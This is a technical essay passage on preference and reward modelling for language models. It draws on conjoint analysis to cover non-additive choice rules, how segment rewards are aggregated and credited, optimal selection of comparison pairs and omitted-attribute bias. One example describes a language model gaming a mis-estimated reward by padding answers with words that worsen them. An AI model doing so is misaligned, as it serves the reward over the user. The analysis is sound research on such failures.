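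Suppose an additive model with four parameters explains 80 per cent of the variance in one reader's ratings, and a model that adds three interactions explains 82 per cent. With 16 ratings, the expected errors are 0.245 and 0.259, so the additive model predicts better even though the interactions are real. With 160 ratings, they are 0.205 and 0.188, so the model with interactions predicts better. Green and Srinivasan mention that the average commercial study used 16 profiles, so much of the evidence for leaving interactions out comes from studies with very little data per person. That evidence gives less support to an additive reward model fitted to many thousands of comparisons.

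Additive models are more likely to fail when the attributes are negatively correlated, so that each option is better in some ways and worse in others. Green and Srinivasan cite a 1989 study by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose which suggests that predictions may then be poor for people who don't trade attributes off against each other. In that study, an additive model with a few selected interactions did well even in these conditions. Negative correlations are common in markets, because products that are worse in every way tend to disappear. But with t attributes, the average correlation can't be below −1/(t − 1), which is −0.2 for six attributes.

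An additive model can predict choices well even if its part-worths are wrong. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes. The estimated parameters changed with the size of the set, as one would expect if people simplify when they face many options, but the study found no support for the prediction that the additive model would become less accurate. A firm could ignore the changing parameters if it only wanted to forecast which apartment people will take, but a developer who wants to use the parameters as rewards can't, because training pushes a language model toward whatever response scores highest, including kinds of response that nobody compared.

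### Rules that allow no trade-off

In an additive model, enough of one good thing can always make up for a lack of another. Some people choose in ways that don't allow this. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, review several such rules:

- **Conjunctive screening.** The person accepts only options that reach a minimum level on every attribute. An answer must be correct, have a source and be under 300 words, and nothing makes up for missing one of these.
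- **Lexicographic choice.** The person compares the options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Correctness decides, and sources matter only between two correct answers or two wrong ones.
- **Elimination by aspects.** The person picks a desirable feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. In Amos Tversky's original version (1972), the chance of picking a feature is proportional to its weight.

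These rules can be very hard to tell apart from additive choice. With part-worths of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4, the two smaller ones together can't outweigh the largest, so the additive model ranks options lexicographically. The complete ranking of the eight antibiotic answers therefore fits both a reader who adds up values and one who considers the other parts only when answers tie on correctness.

Choice shares don't reliably show whether a reader adds up the values of the parts, either. Suppose a reader eliminates by aspects, which means picking a feature at random, in proportion to its weight, and rejecting the answer that lacks it. The weights are 4 for correctness, 1 for a source and 1 for shortness. Between a correct, unsourced, long answer and a wrong, sourced, short one, the reader keeps the correct answer only if they pick correctness. This happens four times in six, or 67 per cent of the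 time, which is close to the 69 per cent that the additive model gives.

Researchers look for these rules by asking people which options they would consider at all, inferring a screening stage from final choices, or asking people to state their rules. Stated rules need checking because, as Hauser and colleagues note, respondents "happily choose profiles with unacceptable levels". In a study of cars, respondents sorted 100 profiles, most taking less than eight seconds per car, and talked through half of them aloud. Independent judges classified 76 per cent of respondents as using a simple rule.

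To test whether choices involve trade-offs, researchers often compare a screening model with an additive model in which no attribute can be more than, say, four times as important as another. Without that limit, the additive model can make the same predictions as a screening model. In a study of handheld GPS devices, screening models predicted held-out judgements better than the limited additive model, but the additive model without the limit did almost as well as the best screening model. The most flexible kind of screening model also allows about 94 billion possible rules for 23 yes-or-no features, so some will fit any small dataset by chance.

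The additive and screening models can support opposite decisions even when they predict almost equally well. The GPS study compared two brands, Magellan and Garmin. Magellan had the higher average part-worth, so the additive model predicted that switching a device's brand from Garmin to Magellan would gain customers. In the screening model, only 12 per cent of respondents screened on brand, and 82 per cent of those wanted Garmin. Brand made no difference to the other 88 per cent of respondents, so this model predicted that the switch would lose customers.

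Readers plausibly screen for dangerous advice, rejecting any response that contains it. If one sentence in an answer about treating a fever recommends a toxic dose, an additive reward might subtract 5 for that sentence and add 0.3 for every helpful one, so 17 helpful sentences would cancel the penalty. To match screening, the penalty has to exceed the total reward the rest of the response could receive, which has no fixed limit because responses can always get longer. Developers can't estimate the right penalty from choices alone. If readers reject the dangerous answer every time, the best-fitting penalty is infinite, and the number a developer gets depends on when training stops or how strongly it discourages large weights. A more informative experiment would keep the dangerous sentence and improve everything else. Readers would choose the answer more often if they were making a trade-off,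 but would still almost never choose it if they were screening.

Decision trees can represent rules of this kind. Min Li (2025) fitted trees with three layers of questions to choices from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people also rated each response on five attributes. The tree for human choices split on the difference in helpfulness between the two responses, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for the choices of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, split on verbosity first. Helpfulness here means the overall helpfulness of the response, so it is bound to predict an overall preference well. This could explain why the order of the human tree looks lexicographic.

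Li's trees also can't represent the source that helps only correct answers. Their only inputs are the differences between two responses' ratings, and the difference in correctness is zero whether both are correct or both are wrong. Li's reward model with a tree on top scored 95.4 on RewardBench, while the model it started from scored 94.3. Li had also trained it on the attribute ratings, so the improvement may not be due to the tree.

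### Sum, average, minimum or product

Interactions between segments raise the same problem, and the aggregation rule determines which interactions a dense reward can represent. Let each sentence have a value between 0 and 1, such as the chance that it is correct, and take three answers:

| Answer | Sentence values | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
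| B | three at 1.0, one at 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| C | six at 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

The sum ranks C first because C is the longest. The other three rules rank A first. The average and the product rank B second, but the minimum ranks it last.

The choice of rule also affects what a model learns to change. Adding another sentence at 0.85 to A raises the total under a sum. It slightly lowers the average, because 0.85 is below A's average, and lowers the product from 0.73 to 0.62. Under the minimum, improving any sentence other than the worst has no effect. Under the product, improving one sentence has little effect while another is close to zero.

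The right rule depends on what the response is for. A reader of a list of day trips may skip the bad ones, so a sum or an average suits that list. A proof needs every step to be correct. Emadi gives the example of 100 steps that are each correct 99 per cent of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but if errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is valid is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

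Training on a reward that counts correct steps can therefore favour the model that fails more often. Suppose another model writes a flawless chain half the time and otherwise gets 90 of the 100 steps right. It averages 95 correct steps per chain, four fewer than Emadi's, but 50 per cent of its chains are valid, compared with 37 per cent of Emadi's.

A model that gets each step right half the time would learn almost nothing from the product, because it would almost never produce a valid chain of 100 steps. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the sum and moving to the product as the model improves.

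Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing how finished responses rank. But training maximises an average over many responses, and taking logarithms can change which model has the higher average. Suppose half of one model's chains have a probability of 1 of being valid and the other half have a probability of 0.01, while all of another model's chains have a probability of 0.3. On average, 50.5 per cent of the first model's chains are valid, compared with 30 per cent of the second's. But the average logarithm of these probabilities is −2.30 for the first model and −1.20 for the second, so a reward built from logarithms would favour the second.

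None of the four rules handles a mistake that the writer corrects. In "7 × 8 = 54. No, it is 56", the first statement is false, but the rest of the calculation can still be correct. A minimum or a product would give the whole response a low value unless the value of the first statement could change after the correction.

Allowing interactions inside a segment doesn't solve this. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses a tree to sort every step of a simulated task into a category with its own reward. For text, "cites a source for a correct claim" could be one category and "cites a source for a wrong claim" another. But the method still adds up the steps' rewards. To estimate these rewards, it first estimates a total for each run from people's choices and then divides that total evenly over the steps.

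Dividing each run's total evenly among its steps makes the categories' estimated rewards too close together. Suppose good steps are worth 1 and neutral ones 0. One run has eight good steps and two neutral ones, totaling 8, and another has two good and eight neutral, totaling 2. Each step then gets 0.8 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. Across both runs, good steps average 0.68 and neutral ones 0.32, a difference of 0.36 when the true difference is 1.

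### Order and memory

A sentence's value can also depend on its position. According to the peak-end rule from psychology, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose a reader scored a response by averaging the values of its best and last sentences. Sentences worth 1, 3 and 0, in that order, would score 1.5, but the same sentences in the order 1, 0, 3 would score 3. Adding the values gives 4 in both cases. A sentence that is neither the best nor the last wouldn't affect the score, so the reader's choices would contain no evidence about how good it is.

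Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, mention the peak-end rule as one reason to give reward models a memory. A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. They write the total for a run as

G = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

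Here h is a hidden state that carries information forward, and δ is the rule that updates it. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent gets a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has already collected a key, but the observed state shows only the agent's position. A model without memory has to give the treasure the same reward whether or not the agent has the key, just as the main-effects model has to give the source the same value regardless of the other parts.

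Early and colleagues trained networks to recover the rewards and the hidden state from total scores alone. When a network predicted only the total, and they calculated each step's reward afterwards as the change in its running prediction, the recovered rewards were often poor. They got better results when the network output a reward for each step and added these up during training. The scores came from a known formula, so the experiments show that such networks can recover a dependence on earlier events, but not that people's judgements have this form.

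For text, the state is everything written so far, so a sentence's reward can depend on any earlier sentence. For example, "take it with food" is useful only if the answer has already named the medicine, and a network that reads all the text so far can learn this. But the network can't make a sentence's reward depend on later text, such as a correction to that sentence.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, add weights that do use the later steps. They fit people's choices between clips of simulated robots with the Bradley–Terry model, using this score as the utility:

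G = Σ_t w_t · r_t

The reward r_t depends on the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the entire clip. The weights add up to 1 and let a few critical moments dominate. Kim and colleagues then trained agents with the learned rewards and compared them with two alternatives, using the same human choices:

| Task | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, with memory | Learned weights and memory | Task's own reward |
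|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Object manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone helped little in the mazes and did worse than no memory in the manipulation tasks. The model with learned weights did much better, but it also used a different kind of network, so the weights may not explain the whole gain.

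The agents in these experiments were trained on r_t without the weights, so they didn't maximise the score fitted to people's choices. The weighted score and the plain sum of rewards can rank clips differently. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1 and 3 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has rewards of 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 each. The weighted scores are 1.2 and 1.5, so the model predicts that people are more likely to choose the second clip, but the plain sums are 4 and 3, which favour the first. If a model predicts choices well because the important information is in its weights, the rewards may not be very useful by themselves.

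### Dividing the value of a combination

Even if someone knew the value of every combination of segments, they would still have to decide how to divide the effect of an interaction. Let sentence A give the correct dose of a painkiller and sentence B say "double that if the pain continues". A alone is worth 1. B alone is worth 0, because it doesn't say what to double. Together they are dangerous, and worth −1:

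v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0, v(AB) = −1

Under the Shapley rule that SCAR uses, A adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes after B, so its credit averages 0. B adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes after A, so its credit averages −1. Each sentence gets its own value plus half the interaction, which is −1 − 1 − 0 = −2.

It seems odd for the correct dose to earn nothing. Whether it should depends on what the number is for:

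| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit each sentence with the change when it was written | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Credit each sentence with what its removal would cost | −1 | −2 | −3 |

An editor who can delete only one sentence needs the last row. Deleting B raises the answer's value by 2, while deleting A raises it by 1. Shapley values are suited to dividing responsibility for the finished answer regardless of the order in which it was written.

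Training a language model to write requires a measure of how much each new sentence changes the answer's value. After A, the model could have stopped with an answer worth 1. Adding B lowered the value to −1, a change of −2, but scoring A at 0 and B at −1 gives B only half of that loss. A training method that credits the second sentence only with its own reward could then favour B over a less harmful sentence, just as attention shares favoured the joke over the citation.

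So A should get 1 if the model can learn to leave out B. If the model currently adds B 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stops, the expected value of an answer that starts with A is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A method that scores A by how the current model usually continues would discourage a correct sentence, then give the same sentence a value of 1 once the model stopped adding B. Even if comparisons between whole answers established all three values of v exactly, they would not determine whether the reward for A should be 1, 0, −1 or −0.6.

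## Which pairs of responses should be compared?

If a researcher can pay for only 300 choices, a poor selection of pairs can more than double the error in a part-worth or make an interaction impossible to detect. With unlimited choices, almost any varied set of pairs would be enough to estimate the part-worths of correctness, sourcing and shortness.

### Four principles that conflict

Designers of choice experiments follow four principles, and *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) discusses the trade-offs among them. Orthogonality means that the attributes vary independently. Level balance means that each level of an attribute appears equally often. Minimal overlap means that the options in a choice share as few levels as possible, because a shared level cancels out of the comparison. Utility balance means that the options are about equally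 attractive, so the choice is hard to predict.

To see the conflicts, we need a measure of how much a set of choices reveals. For Bradley–Terry choices, it is the information matrix:

I = Σ_i p_i · (1 − p_i) · d_i · d_iᵀ

Here d_i lists the differences in attributes between the two options in choice i, d_i·d_iᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of its entries, and p_i is the chance that the reader picks the first option. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be picked, 0.10 when one is picked 88 per cent of the time and 0.04 when one is picked 96 per cent of the time. With many choices, the inverse of I approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates, so the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors.

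The D-criterion ranks designs by the determinant of I. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for all the part-worths together. The table compares four designs for the antibiotic answers, with true part-worths of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 and 300 choices divided equally among the pairs:

| Design | Differences in (correct, sourced, short) | Determinant | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
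| One attribute at a time | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 5,400 | 0.31, 0.22, 0.20 |
| Every attribute differs | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) | 29,800 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.17 |
| Every attribute differs, no lopsided pair | (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) | 36,500 | 0.23, 0.21, 0.17 |
| Close contests | (1, −1, −1), (0, 1, −1), (0, 0, 1) | 12,300 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.20 |

In the first design, each attribute has its own 100 choices. They supply 10.5, 21.4 and 24.0 units of information, and the determinant is the product of these three numbers. In the second design, all 300 choices carry information about all three attributes. The first design would need about 530 choices to match the second design's determinant.

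The second design is orthogonal and balanced and has no overlap, but its first pair compares the best profile with the worst. Readers pick the best one 96% of the time, so these choices reveal little. Moving them to the other three pairs improves utility balance and raises the determinant to 36,500, but the design is no longer orthogonal. If readers cared about none of the attributes, they would pick each profile in a pair half the time, and the same move would lower the determinant from 422,000 to 250,000.

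According to Huber and Zwerina, designers had traditionally assumed that all coefficients were zero, which makes every pair look equally balanced. Huber and Zwerina instead used rough prior estimates of the coefficients. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given accuracy by 10 to 50 per cent. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the estimates were badly wrong.

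A design with a higher determinant can still make some part-worths less precise. Removing the lopsided pair raises the standard error for correctness from 0.20 to 0.23, because errors in the values of correctness and a source now tend to occur together. The close contests have more than twice the determinant of the first design, but their estimate for correctness is much less precise, because the researcher can calculate it only by adding up the results of all three comparisons.

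### When an interaction looks like a part-worth

A researcher who can't afford to use all eight profiles might use only half of them. Suppose the readers are the careful ones who value a source only in a correct answer, and they don't care about length:

| Profile | Utility |
|---|---|
| correct, sourced, short | 2.8 |
| correct, unsourced, long | 2.0 |
| wrong, sourced, long | 0.0 |
| wrong, unsourced, short | 0.0 |

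This selection gives a wrong estimate even though each level appears twice and the three attributes are uncorrelated. The short answers have an average utility of 1.4 and the long ones 1.0, so the analyst concludes that shortness is worth 0.4, although the readers are indifferent to length.

The error comes from aliasing, which occurs when a design makes two effects indistinguishable. If we code each attribute as +1 or −1, the code for shortness in these four profiles always equals the code for correctness times the code for sourcing. Each attribute's main effect is therefore mixed with the interaction of the other two.

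Adding more readers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because part-worths of 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4 reproduce every utility difference among the four profiles exactly. The four profiles the researcher left out would give shortness a value of −0.4. Using all eight profiles gives the correct value of zero.

The design in which every attribute differs avoids this false result but can't detect the interaction. Its pairs are opposite profiles, and reversing two attributes leaves their product unchanged, so the interaction cancels. To detect it, the researcher has to compare sourced and unsourced answers that are both correct, and also sourced and unsourced answers that are both wrong. The answers in each of these pairs overlap on correctness, so minimal overlap conflicts with detecting interactions.

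The number of interactions grows much faster than the number of attributes. With k attributes of L levels each, there are k(L − 1) main effects and k(k − 1)/2 × (L − 1)² pairwise interaction terms:

| Attributes | Main effects | Pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with two levels | 3 | 3 |
| 14 with two levels | 14 | 91 |
| 10 with four levels | 30 | 405 |
| 4,096 with two levels | 4,096 | 8,386,560 |

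The last row has as many attributes as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has features. Traditional designs help little at this scale. According to *New algorithms for generating balanced efficient stated preference designs*, orthogonal designs generally can't estimate two-way interactions, and their number of choice situations usually grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### What correlated attributes cost

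Attributes needn't move in perfect step to cause trouble. Longer answers usually contain more facts, so a pair that differs in one tends to differ in the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two differences, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and let w be the average of p(1 − p). If how close a contest is doesn't depend on these differences, n choices give each weight a variance of

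1 / ( n · w · (1 − ρ²) )

With ρ = 0.9, the last factor is 0.19 and the variance is 5.3 times what it would be without correlation, so the researcher needs about 5,300 choices to estimate the value as precisely as 1,000 would allow without correlation. A correlation of 0.5 raises the variance by only a third, but a correlation of 0.99 makes it 50 times as large.

The sum of the two weights becomes easier to estimate as ρ rises, but the difference between them becomes harder to estimate. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the estimated sum falls from 2 to 1.05, in units of 1/(nw), while the variance of the estimated difference rises from 2 to 20. A reward model can therefore predict choices accurately as long as length and facts occur together, even if it assigns the value of the facts to length. This error matters once a language model learns to write long answers without the facts.

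A few unusual pairs greatly reduce the variance. If one pair in ten had the opposite correlation, with the longer answer usually containing fewer facts, the overall correlation would fall to 0.72, and the variance would be 2.1 times what it would be with no correlation, instead of 5.3 times.

### Two samples from one model

Preference datasets rarely include such pairs on purpose. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice. The initial language model writes several answers to each prompt, with different amounts of randomness, and people compare two of them chosen at random.

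Two responses from the same model have most features in common. If the model cites a source 95 per cent of the time, the chance that only one of two responses cites a source is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent. Only about 95 of 1,000 pairs then help to estimate the value of citing a source, and the standard error of that estimate is more than three times what it would be if every pair differed in this way. The differences that do occur are often correlated, as length and citations were in the earlier example of three pairs.

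*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) also points out that near-duplicate responses leave some parameters impossible to learn, however many choices people make. In the paper's simulations, drawing pairs according to the initial model's probabilities worked poorly and improved little with more data. Choosing pairs uniformly from the available responses worked better.

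Samples from one model tend to be similar in quality, which keeps p(1 − p) near its maximum. But this factor can't exceed 0.25, while doubling the differences in attributes quadruples d·dᵀ. Taking the two answers from different models produces larger differences, though these may be correlated, since one model's answers may be both longer and better sourced.

### Random profiles and realistic profiles

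Political scientists usually avoid correlated attributes by drawing each attribute independently and giving every level the same chance. A simple difference between averages then estimates each average marginal component effect (AMCE). But equal chances also make unusual combinations as common as ordinary ones, which can affect the estimates when attributes interact.

de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88 per cent of the conjoint studies in major political science journals from 2014 to 2018 used uniform randomisation. They re-examined an experiment by Yoshikuni Ono and Barry Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Two thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. Among the 296 Republicans in the Congress used for comparison,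 there were only three.

Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points under the uniform distribution. To simulate the experiment with more realistic candidates, de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all two-way interactions to the original choices. In the simulations, being a woman lowered the chance by 1.98 points when the other attributes matched those of Republican legislators, and raised it by 5.69 points when they matched those of Democrats. The effect hardly changed for presidential candidates, because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

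The AMCE changes only if there is an interaction and the distribution changes. That is why, for the careful readers of antibiotic answers, the average value of a source depended on the share of correct answers.

A researcher can build the target distribution into the experiment in three ways:

- Draw whole profiles with the frequencies they have in the target population, which requires data on how all the attributes occur together.
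- Draw each attribute independently with its realistic frequency. This gives the right average if there are no interactions among three or more attributes.
- Draw the attribute of interest uniformly and the others from their realistic joint distribution. de la Cuesta and colleagues show that this is the most efficient of the three for a single attribute when the effect doesn't depend on the competing profile.

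Reweighting an experiment afterwards is also possible, but it reduces the effective sample size. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct and the target is 90 per cent correct. The correct answers get a weight of 1.8 and the wrong ones 0.2, which leaves an effective sample of (Σw)²/Σw², or about 610. If ten independent background attributes all needed this correction, the effective sample would be about 7. Modelling the interactions avoids such extreme weights, but the estimates are still imprecise. In the candidate experiment, this approach gave a 95 per cent interval of −6.39 to 0.63 points for women with Republican profiles, compared with −3.30 to −1.10 in the simulated design that was realistic from the start.

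In reward modelling, the language model's answers change as it trains. Data that match its current answers measure the average value of a source now, but may include too few unusual combinations to show how that value will change. Uniform data cover those combinations better, but the average they give doesn't describe any model's answers. If a developer expects interactions, uniform data are the safer starting point, provided that the reward model can represent those interactions and nobody treats the average as a part-worth.

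### Optimal designs for reward models

Developers usually can't choose attributes one by one, but they can generate many responses cheaply and select which pairs people judge. Most work on this problem represents each response by features from a language model's last layer and uses the difference between two responses' features as d.

Scheid and colleagues select all the pairs before anyone labels them, which suits the way companies hire raters. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the differences that the current selection covers worst. The goal is a small simple regret, the largest loss on any prompt from picking the response that the fitted reward ranks first. They prove that this regret is as small as any method can guarantee in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Two excellent responses with nearly the same features make a poor pair, because comparing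 them reveals little about the rest of the feature space.

This method uses Σ d·dᵀ and leaves out p(1 − p), which nobody knows before the first labels arrive. In the antibiotic example, a researcher who left it out would keep the lopsided pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) argues against designs based on this linear approximation because they aren't guaranteed to be optimal for Bradley–Terry choices. Its method updates the estimated probabilities as labels come in and chooses the rater along with the pair.

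The best rater depends on the pair. Suppose a rater's consistency, b, multiplies every utility difference, so that one choice gives information b²·p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ. When two answers differ in utility by 0.4, a rater with b = 2 gives 3.6 times as much information as one with b = 1. When they differ by 2.0, the more consistent rater gives about a third less, because that rater's choice is almost certain in advance.

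*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Classical design criteria applied to the last layer gave the best and most stable results. Another rule picked the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50 per cent. Its weakness is that two identical responses have a probability of exactly 50 per cent, but comparing them reveals nothing because d = 0. Useful pairs have large differences in their features but only moderate differences in reward.

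They also found that labelling became more efficient when people could compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons can reveal the constant that each prompt adds to the values of its responses, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. But a preference between answers to different questions, such as one about colds and one about tax, is harder to interpret.

### Accurate weights or a better language model?

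These criteria differ mainly in which errors they count. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want the reward model to predict the winner of every pair. An estimated reward difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 is enough to identify the winner, while 0.2 ± 0.4 leaves it uncertain even though the interval is narrower. They therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference and choose comparisons that reduce the largest of these ratios. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

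Near-ties take many choices to settle. If two answers differ by 0.4 in utility, it takes about 100 direct comparisons to put the estimated difference 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,540. Ranking the closer pair wrongly lowers a user's utility by at most 0.1, so a developer who only wants good responses has little reason to pay for those labels. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses well, and that regret doesn't count mistakes below first place. Those mistakes matter if training uses the scores of mediocre responses, as it usually does, but small mistakes still matter less than large ones.

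Han and colleagues instead choose pairs for the quality of the final language model. They measure it by the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and they analyse Direct Preference Optimization. For a design D with n choices, they bound the loss compared with the best possible model, up to a constant, by

tr( F · Σ_D† ) / n

The matrix Σ_D measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each combination of parameters, and † marks an inverse that ignores combinations the data can't identify. F measures how much an error in each combination changes the responses the best model would write. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries, so the formula weights each estimation error by its effect on those responses. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor.

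Suppose errors in one parameter matter nine times as much as errors in another. Dividing the choices equally between them gives a loss proportional to 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Giving the first parameter three quarters of the choices lowers this to 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16. The estimate of the second parameter becomes less accurate, but the final model is better. The equal split is optimal under the D-criterion, which doesn't account for how much each error matters.

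The ideal design depends on the unknown best model, so Han and colleagues use the initial model instead. They prove that this works well if the two models are close, and in simulations their design did almost as well as the ideal. With 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the loss was 4 to 44 per cent lower than with Dope, a design for learning rankings. It was 58 to 61 per cent lower than with a single-batch version of *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects pairs for Direct Preference Optimization within a fixed labelling budget.

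They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on 50 or 60 per cent of 160,800 preference pairs. GPT-4.1, as judge, chose Pythia's responses over the dataset's reference answers more often when the new criterion had selected the training pairs than when they were selected arbitrarily. The gain is encouraging, but the comparison didn't include another optimal design, and the criterion hasn't been tested on much larger models. A developer who wants better responses should still start from this criterion, because it counts the errors that affect responses.

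### Designs for segment values

Nearly all these methods describe each response with a single list of features for the whole text. Choosing better pairs therefore improves the estimate of a response's total value, but not the estimate of how that total is divided among its sentences.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) comes closer to estimating segment values. It studies agents that act in many steps and assumes that each step's reward is a weighted sum of that step's features. Adding up each feature over a run, with later steps discounted, gives a list of totals for the run, and d is the difference between two runs' lists. The same weights score whole runs and single steps, so a design that estimates the weights accurately also recovers the step rewards.

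For text, the features might be counts of citations, explanations and jokes, and an optimal design would compare answers with different numbers of each. But the method would still assume that a citation is worth the same in any two answers with the same features.

Without such an assumption, no selection of complete answers can determine the sentence rewards. In the earlier example with 14 sentence rewards and only seven independent differences, the information matrix has rank at most seven, so its determinant is zero for every design. Optimal-design methods often add a small constant to the diagonal, which makes the determinant positive. These methods then return a value for every sentence reward, but in seven directions the values come from the added constant rather than the readers' choices.

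The criterion that Han and colleagues propose gives these directions no weight. Potential shaping doesn't change the best language model, so using labels to tell (1, 0, 1) from (5, −4, 1) would be wasteful for training. But someone interested in the values of sentences needs to tell them apart.

Pairs that differ in a single sentence, or that show the same answer with and without a sentence, are more useful for that purpose. They resemble the one-attribute-at-a-time design, which needed 530 choices where an orthogonal design needed 300. But the difference they measure is valid for that answer even if the values of the parts don't add up to the value of the whole. If someone can edit the sentence without disturbing the rest, repeating the comparison in other answers shows whether the sentence's value depends on the surrounding text.

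Even then, the choices measure the edit's effect on the whole answer. If editing one sentence also changes the value of a later one, dividing the effect between the two requires either a further assumption or comparisons of fragments, and none of these designs selects such comparisons.

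## Can one property of a text be changed while the rest stays fixed?

A conjoint researcher can add a source to a profile by changing one entry in a table, but adding a source to a written answer requires writing a sentence, which also makes the answer longer and may change its tone or bring in a new fact. Developers usually collect finished answers instead, so they have to decide which attributes matter and measure them.

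This can go wrong in two ways. Readers may respond to an attribute the analyst left off the list, or they may guess at something the answer doesn't show.

### An attribute missing from the list

Suppose readers dislike extra words but like useful facts:

U = −0.1 × hundreds of words + 0.3 × facts

An analyst measures only length. In the data, each extra hundred words comes with two more facts on average. The estimated coefficient on length is then

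b = β₁ + β₂ · δ

where β₁ is the value of the listed attribute, β₂ is the value of the omitted one, and δ is the average change in the omitted attribute for each unit of the listed one. Here b = −0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.5, so the analyst concludes that readers like long answers. A language model trained on that estimate could add 300 words of padding, gain 1.5 in reward and make the answer worse by 0.3.

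This omitted-variable formula is exact for a linear regression on utilities. When the data are choices, the unmeasured facts also act as noise, which shrinks the coefficient. If the difference in facts between two answers varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is about 0.47 instead of 0.5. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, although it would reduce the imprecision caused by correlation between two listed attributes. Randomised conjoint designs avoid the problem by drawing the attributes independently, which makes δ zero on average.

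Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, faced this problem when they tried to find out what a reward model rewards. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in 160,800 pairs for 19 attributes, then regressed the reward model's scores on the labels. With the other labelled attributes held equal, a harmless text scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and an eloquent text scored 0.81 more than one that wasn't. In an earlier version of the reward model, which had not yet trained on these data, a harmless text scored 0.85 less and an eloquent text 1.40 more.

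Revel and colleagues removed an attribute from the regression if the others explained more than 80 per cent of its variance. This is a common way to make estimates more precise, but it can also make them less accurate because, by the formula above, it transfers the removed attribute's value to the attributes that predict it.

Measuring more attributes can considerably improve predictions of which response is preferred. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra measurements: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. They measured how well the models' scores separated preferred from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of ten models scored above 0.74 without the extra measurements, and the best reached 0.84 with them. Each attribute had only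 a weak effect alone, and their interactions mattered. However, length may still be a proxy for the facts a response contains.

### What readers infer from what they see

Most readers of a medical answer can't check whether it is correct. Suppose they think a long answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct and a short one 60 per cent. If correctness is worth 2.0 and shortness 0.4, the long answer gains 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 for its apparent correctness and loses 0.4 for its length, so readers choose it 55 per cent of the time. If they knew both answers were correct, they would choose the long one only 40 per cent of the time.

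Conjoint researchers call this masking. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of voters who guess a candidate's position on gay marriage from the candidate's party. The estimated effect of party is likely to shrink when the survey also states the position. Both estimates are valid, but the one made without the position stated includes the effect of voters' guesses about it. Randomising the attributes doesn't remove masking, because respondents can still guess an unstated attribute from the stated ones.

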